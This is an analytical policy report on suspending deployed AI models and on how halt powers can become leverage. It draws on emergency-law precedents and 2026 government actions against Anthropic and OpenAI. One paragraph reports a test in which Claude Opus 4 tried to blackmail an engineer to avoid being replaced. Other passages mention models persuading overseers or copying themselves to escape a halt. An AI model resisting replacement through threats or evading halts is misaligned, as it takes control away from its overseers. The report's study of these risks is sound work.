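The leading developers' published safety policies contain little about stopping a model already in use. According to Perez, Anthropic's policy of July 2026 commits it to delay development or deployment in some circumstances, and Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model from release. OpenAI's policy commits it to halt further development at a critical level of capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. None of the three policies requires the company to maintain a way to interrupt a running model.

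Such a halt can be limited. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model it was developing, had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities. It paused the internal uses that did not meet stricter security rules and moved the model to isolated test environments, but development continued.

Microsoft's 2022 general AI standard goes further in one respect by requiring developers to help the people overseeing a system understand when and how to interrupt it. Developers must also document how to roll the system back and how long this takes.

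The companies do more than these documents describe. OpenAI's thirty-minute rule for suspicious agents applies to running systems, and Anthropic withdrew its models within hours of the June order. But a company can change such practices whenever they become expensive, and outsiders may not notice.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a more detailed internal rule for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. The rule mainly concerns training. Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could have a training run halted immediately by asking one designated person, whose job would be to carry out the request. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would have no contact with the model during their turn, so that the model could not persuade them to ignore a request.

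Longer pauses would need more senior approval. The employee might have to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the teams found the threat credible, the matter would go to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The board would make the final decision. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to present evidence that it was safe to continue.

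Similarly, any worker on a Toyota production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an employee might abuse such a power to sabotage the project, and considers letting staff only request a pause, which someone else would have to approve quickly. That would reduce the risk of sabotage but could be too slow if a model were escaping. A compromise is to require senior approval for a pause to continue after the first hour, which would limit the damage a saboteur could do alone.

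This arrangement fits Posner's inequality, because a longer pause usually does more harm and should therefore need better evidence. Suppose the manufacturer could lose €1 million to fraud, and pausing the payment agent costs €1,000 for an hour, €20,000 overnight or €250,000 for two weeks. The chance of fraud needed to justify a pause is the cost of the pause divided by the sum of that cost and the possible fraud loss (for two weeks, €250,000 ÷ €1,250,000). That gives about 0.1 per cent for an hour, 2 per cent overnight and 20 per cent for two weeks. A clerk's unease would be enough for the one-hour pause, the finance manager could approve the overnight one, and the two-week pause should go to the directors. The firm would also have to limit repeated requests, or a clerk could keep the agent off all day with a series of one-hour pauses.

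## Evidence on suspension as a means of coercion

A party that can halt another may never need to, because the threat can be enough. Suppose the vendor of the manufacturer's payment agent may suspend the agent for up to 30 days if it suspects misuse, and each day without the agent costs the manufacturer €20,000. During contract renewal talks, the vendor mentions that it has noticed some unusual payments. Even if every payment was genuine, the manufacturer would lose less by accepting any price rise below €600,000 (30 × €20,000) than by sitting out a full 30-day suspension.

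In general, if a halt costs the halted party L a day and can last T days, whoever threatens it can extract concessions worth up to L × T. The threatened party would offer less if it suspected a bluff, and might offer more if a long halt could ruin it, since the daily loss then grows with time.

A regulator that threatens to suspend a company unless it repairs a dangerous fault is using its power properly. The threat becomes coercive when the party threatening suspension demands something unrelated to the danger, such as a higher price. Such threats are hard to study because when they succeed, there is no suspension to record.

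The table shows how much the vendor's threat would be worth under different rules, assuming the vendor has no real evidence of misuse. The figures are invented.

| Rule | Assumed effect | Value of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | The suspension lasts 30 days | €600,000 |
| Shorter limit | It lasts 3 days and the vendor can't renew it | €60,000 |
| Stated reasons | The vendor must first give specific evidence, and can find a plausible pretext one time in four | €150,000 |
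| Compensation | The manufacturer recovers 80 per cent of its loss | €120,000 |
| Fast review | After 2 days, an outsider ends nine in ten baseless suspensions | €96,000 |
| All four | The effects multiply | €2,100 |

The last figure is too low, because a pretext good enough to put in writing may also fool the reviewer. The table also leaves out a benefit of compensation, which is that it makes the threat expensive for the vendor to carry out. This gives the manufacturer more reason to doubt the threat and refuse the vendor's demand.

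A coercer also needs to control when the suspension ends. If only an independent reviewer can lift it, the vendor can't offer to lift it in exchange for a higher price, although the vendor can still offer not to start one.

### Emergency powers that did not end

About nine in ten national constitutions contain provisions for emergencies, which are supposed to be temporary and typically give the executive more power and citizens fewer rights. Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" with these provisions: they specify who can declare an emergency and how, but don't adequately specify how it should end.

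Israel has been in a state of emergency since May 1948. Under the original law, individual emergency regulations expired after three months, but the emergency itself had no end date. A later law limited each declaration to one year but let the Knesset, Israel's parliament, renew it any number of times, and the Knesset has always done so. Israel has fought several wars in that time, so the danger was often real, but ministers also used emergency powers for other purposes. All 204 emergency regulations issued between 1974 and 1982 concerned labour disputes and economic matters.

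Israel's Supreme Court has been more successful at limiting particular emergency measures than the state of emergency itself. In 2012 it dismissed a 1999 petition against the emergency, finding that the government had made enough progress towards making some laws independent of it. But in 2020 it told the government to stop using emergency regulations for COVID-19 contact tracing unless the Knesset set up a committee to oversee them within five days.

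In Brazil, the president can issue provisional measures, which have the force of law before Congress votes on them. The 1988 constitution made them expire after 30 days, but presidents simply reissued them, thousands of times. A 2001 amendment set a limit of 60 days with one renewal. It also left the measures then in force standing until someone repealed them or Congress made a final decision, so some temporary measures became indefinite. A measure that Congress has not voted on within 45 days now blocks other business, which gave the president a new way to pressure legislators.

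South Africa's rules are stricter. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time, and courts can rule on whether it is valid. The first extension needs a simple majority and later ones need 60 per cent. But when COVID-19 arrived, the government declared a state of disaster under a different law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote. The state of disaster lasted just over two years. A strict limit on one power may therefore achieve little if officials can use a looser one instead, as American officials could with export controls.

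### Comparing emergencies across countries

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) examines how common such abuse is across countries. It compares 853 emergency declarations with the constitutions that governed them and identifies 115, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. A government can break the rules by declaring an emergency without proper grounds, by exceeding its powers during one, or by keeping it going too long. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies.

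Requiring a second chamber of parliament to approve the declaration was associated with a higher chance of illegality. This may be because governments skip votes they expect to lose, but a constitution with more requirements also gives governments more requirements to violate. The finding is therefore weak evidence that the extra vote makes abuse worse.

The pandemic reversed part of this pattern. In *Covid and the Constitution*, Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies. They were also more likely where the constitution gave the government more freedom in an emergency, so broad powers did not remove the temptation to exceed them. Surprisingly, they were also more likely where the rule of law was stronger.

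*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) reports that constitutional constraints appear to influence when governments declare emergencies, even governments installed by military coups. It also reports that governments were more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil during an economic crisis. This may be because unrest is more dangerous then, or because governments have more reason to silence their opponents.

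Evidence suggests that larger emergency powers do not save lives, a benefit that might have justified their risk. Researchers can test this by scoring each constitution on how easily the government can declare an emergency and how much power it then gains, and comparing death tolls after natural disasters, which governments do not cause. In up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, more people died where the government stood to gain more power, after adjusting for the number of people affected, national income, population and type of government. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of the association.

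This held whether or not the government had actually declared an emergency. A power may change behaviour even when nobody uses it, as the L × T argument predicts. Alternatively, the constitution may be a marker for something else that kills people in disasters, such as poor administration.

### Making each renewal harder

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to prevent the routine renewal of emergency powers. The president could act alone for a week or two, until Congress had time to vote. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60 per cent, the two after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent.

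Nearly everyone may support emergency measures just after an attack, but support would stay as high as 80 per cent only if most of the opposition also recognised the danger. In Israel's 120-seat Knesset, 80 per cent is 96 votes, far more than a governing coalition usually has. Ackerman also wanted the opposition to control the committees that oversee the emergency, and the government to compensate innocent people it had detained.

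In their reply, *The anti-emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Patrick Gudridge objected to the idea of gaps in the Constitution during which leaders may do whatever they think will save the nation. The legal scholar David Cole argued that Ackerman's plan would let the government detain people without evidence against them as individuals, and that courts had protected rights better than Ackerman claimed. In *This Is Not a War*, Ackerman defended his approach as a way to avoid permanent and widespread damage to basic rights.

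The rising majorities could be combined with stronger protection for individuals, and neither objection is mainly about them. But an 80 per cent threshold would let 21 of 100 senators end an emergency that was still necessary, or demand favours for continuing it. The rule would take leverage from the president and give some of it to a minority in Congress.

A company or regulator could use this idea on a smaller scale. Continuing a suspension might require three votes on a five-person panel for the first week, four for the next month and all five after that. Requiring all five would let any one member end the suspension, so it would be safe only where the panel could replace the suspension with a milder measure, such as limits on what the agent may do.

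### A drilling ban that came back

A halt may continue even after a court blocks it. On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 workers and started a huge spill in the Gulf of Mexico. In late May, the US Interior Department imposed a six-month moratorium on most deepwater drilling there, which stopped work on 33 wells. The moratorium applied across the industry rather than to one company.

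A company that supplied ships to the rigs sued, and on 22 June Judge Martin Feldman issued a preliminary injunction against the ban. He found that the department had not explained why a failure on one rig showed an imminent danger on all the others. He also criticised a government report that wrongly implied that outside engineers had endorsed the ban.

On 12 July the Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, withdrew the ban and issued another. The new ban defined the affected rigs by their equipment instead of water depth, but had much the same effect. Salazar gave fuller reasons for it, including that crews and ships fighting the existing spill could not have dealt with a second one. He lifted the ban in October, seven weeks early, but the department did not approve another well of the kind it had banned until the end of February 2011.

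Feldman held the department in contempt for reissuing the ban. An appeals court overturned that ruling in 2012 because his injunction had barred the department from enforcing the first ban but not from issuing a new one.

Deepwater rigs could cost several hundred thousand dollars a day, so their owners had good reason not to wait. In July, Diamond Offshore announced it was moving one to Egypt. Several others left the Gulf later, though most stayed. The halt was formally reversible, but a rig with a new contract overseas would not be back for months or years.

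There is little sign that officials wanted to extract anything from the drilling companies, but an official who did could use the same method. A time limit or court ruling therefore has to cover any new order with substantially the same effect, based on the same evidence.

### Was the order to Anthropic leverage?

The government presented its June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a reluctant response to a security risk that the company would not fix. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said the experience had damaged trust. Officials believed Anthropic could have avoided the order by engaging more deeply.

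According to Fox Business, an official said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive was at a wellness retreat. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had been hard to reach, saying there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. In its statement that evening, Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and did not accuse the government of retaliation.

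Rozenshtein wrote that, from Anthropic's perspective, the June order looked at best like an overreaction and at worst like part of a vindictive campaign. The Pentagon had already tried to blacklist the company, and TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* reports that a federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for protected speech. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. But Hegseth did not issue the order, and a hostile motive at the Pentagon would not prove that the department that issued it had the same motive.

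The treatment of comparable models is stronger evidence. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans for similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, which is hard to explain if the capabilities were the problem. The government could reply that only Anthropic had failed to cooperate. If so, the order was partly a response to the company's attitude. A company's attitude can be a legitimate safety concern, as it was when California stopped trusting Cruise, but such an order also shows other companies that resisting the government can lead to the same treatment.

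Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the order did not improve safety, and that the government used its least accountable instrument just ten days after choosing a voluntary framework for reviewing AI models. Anthropic's later tests support the claim about safety, but they don't show what evidence officials had on 12 June.

The terms for ending the order also provide evidence both for and against coercion. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, cited "significant progress" on the risks when he allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. According to Fox Business, his official reason for withdrawing the remaining controls was a new evaluation of the risk that the models would be diverted. But Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported that Anthropic also agreed to cooperate on protocols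 for future models and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick warned that he could bring the restrictions back if the company did not keep its commitments.

These commitments all concern security, and there is no public evidence that officials demanded money or political support. But a commitment about future models goes well beyond repairing one bypass in Fable 5, and Anthropic made it while its best products were offline under an order with no end date. **The order probably began as a safety measure and then served as leverage.** It is unknown whether some officials also wanted to punish the company.

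### The request to OpenAI

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked, but not ordered, OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners before any wider release. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

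OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened the model to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). It had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but not that the government would approve each customer. OpenAI said this process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems, but accepted it as the "strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It released the model more widely on 9 July.

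The safety case for the request is reasonable. GPT-5.6 was strong at finding software flaws, and OpenAI planned two more weeks of testing by human attackers. A short preview before launch also harms users less than withdrawing a model they already depend on. However, OpenAI itself assessed that the model did not reach the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities.

Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI called its decision voluntary. Perez notes that the June executive order on AI expressly did not authorise mandatory approval before release, and that OpenAI's delay rested on voluntary agreements. But OpenAI agreed to the delay less than two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's models offline.

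A company might comply with a request it thinks is unjustified because refusing could cost it more. Suppose an official requests a 14-day delay, and each day of delay would cost the company as much as a day under a government order. If the company expects an order to last 20 days, complying is cheaper only if it thinks the chance that refusal would lead to an order is above 70 per cent (14 ÷ 20). If it expects the order to last 100 days, the threshold falls to 14 per cent. The longer an official can keep a halt in place, the less likely the halt has to be for the threat to work.

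This doesn't prove that OpenAI delayed its release because it feared an order. Axios reported that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, and OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government or shared some of its concern. The delay was at least partly a safety measure, and the government had leverage whether or not anyone mentioned it.

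Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school's Accountable AI Lab, who calls the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Critics warn that without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour some companies over others. A company can challenge a formal order in court, but not a request it has agreed to.

### Vendors, rivals and machines

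The US government worries that others could shut off AI systems it relies on. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, a national security memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A week later, the order to Anthropic cut off allied governments from a model that some of them were using to find weaknesses in critical systems. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight".

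Under the memorandum's solution, a customer that prevents its supplier from stopping a system also loses one way to stop it in an emergency. The manufacturer could keep that safeguard but weaken its vendor's threat by arranging a second supplier in advance. If switching suppliers cuts the daily loss from €20,000 to €4,000, a 30-day suspension would cost the manufacturer €120,000 instead of €600,000.

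In June 2025, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, a maker of coding software, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, was reportedly buying Windsurf at the time. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned a shortage of computing power. A company may choose its customers, but it would be wrong to call such a decision a safety suspension.

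A rival can also try to persuade an official to order a halt. The warning about Fable 5 came from Amazon, which develops its own AI models. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose from the suspension, and no public evidence suggests that it acted to hurt a competitor. An authority that accepts secret reports from competitors still needs to test them itself before it extends a halt.

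Criminals might also exploit a suspension mechanism. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argues that a mandatory kill switch would create a new way to break in, and compares it to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encrypted telephones in which the government would hold the keys. An intruder who gained control of the switch could demand a ransom from every company connected to it. Giving separate systems separate switches, and requiring more than one person to operate the largest, would limit what an intruder could gain by seizing any one switch.

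An AI system that can halt people could make threats too. In a test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer by threatening to reveal an affair if the engineer went ahead and replaced it. A payment agent able to lock managers out of the bank account could make a more direct threat. An agent that can only place a short hold on a payment, and can't extend or lift the hold, has very little to bargain with.

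### Fast at first, stricter later

The opposite danger is that safeguards against abuse will make a halt too slow. A regulator that must hold a hearing, consult two other departments and write a detailed justification before stopping an agent may finish after the agent has copied itself elsewhere. Of the safeguards in the table, time limits, compensation and review take effect after the system has stopped. Only the duty to give reasons first delays a halt, and an authority can meet most of that duty by recording the evidence in a sentence and explaining it fully later.

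Ackerman's plan and South Africa's constitution both work this way, with a short period of freedom followed by tighter control. Both are designed for governments facing wars and disasters, so the first stage lasts for weeks. For an order against an AI company, it could be much shorter:

1. For the first 48 hours, one authorised official can halt the system on reasonable suspicion, after recording the evidence.
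2. To continue after that, the official must give the company written reasons and say what it has to do to resume.
3. After seven days, the order lapses unless an independent judge who has seen the evidence, including any secret evidence, extends it.
4. Each later extension needs stronger evidence, and the government pays for the company's losses if the order proves unjustified.

If a halt costs the company $10 million a day, an official who can impose one alone for two days can threaten it with a loss of $20 million, compared with $300 million if the power lasted 30 days. Even $20 million is a lot of money, and a two-day halt could cost far more just before a product launch or share sale. A judge should therefore be available within hours when the company can show that the timing would do unusual damage.

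The authority must also not be able to renew a suspension whenever it expires. A second suspension should require evidence that was not available for the first, or a clear change in the danger. Officials may sometimes have to let a system resume while they still have doubts, but they could keep milder restrictions in place and halt it again if they find something new through monitoring.
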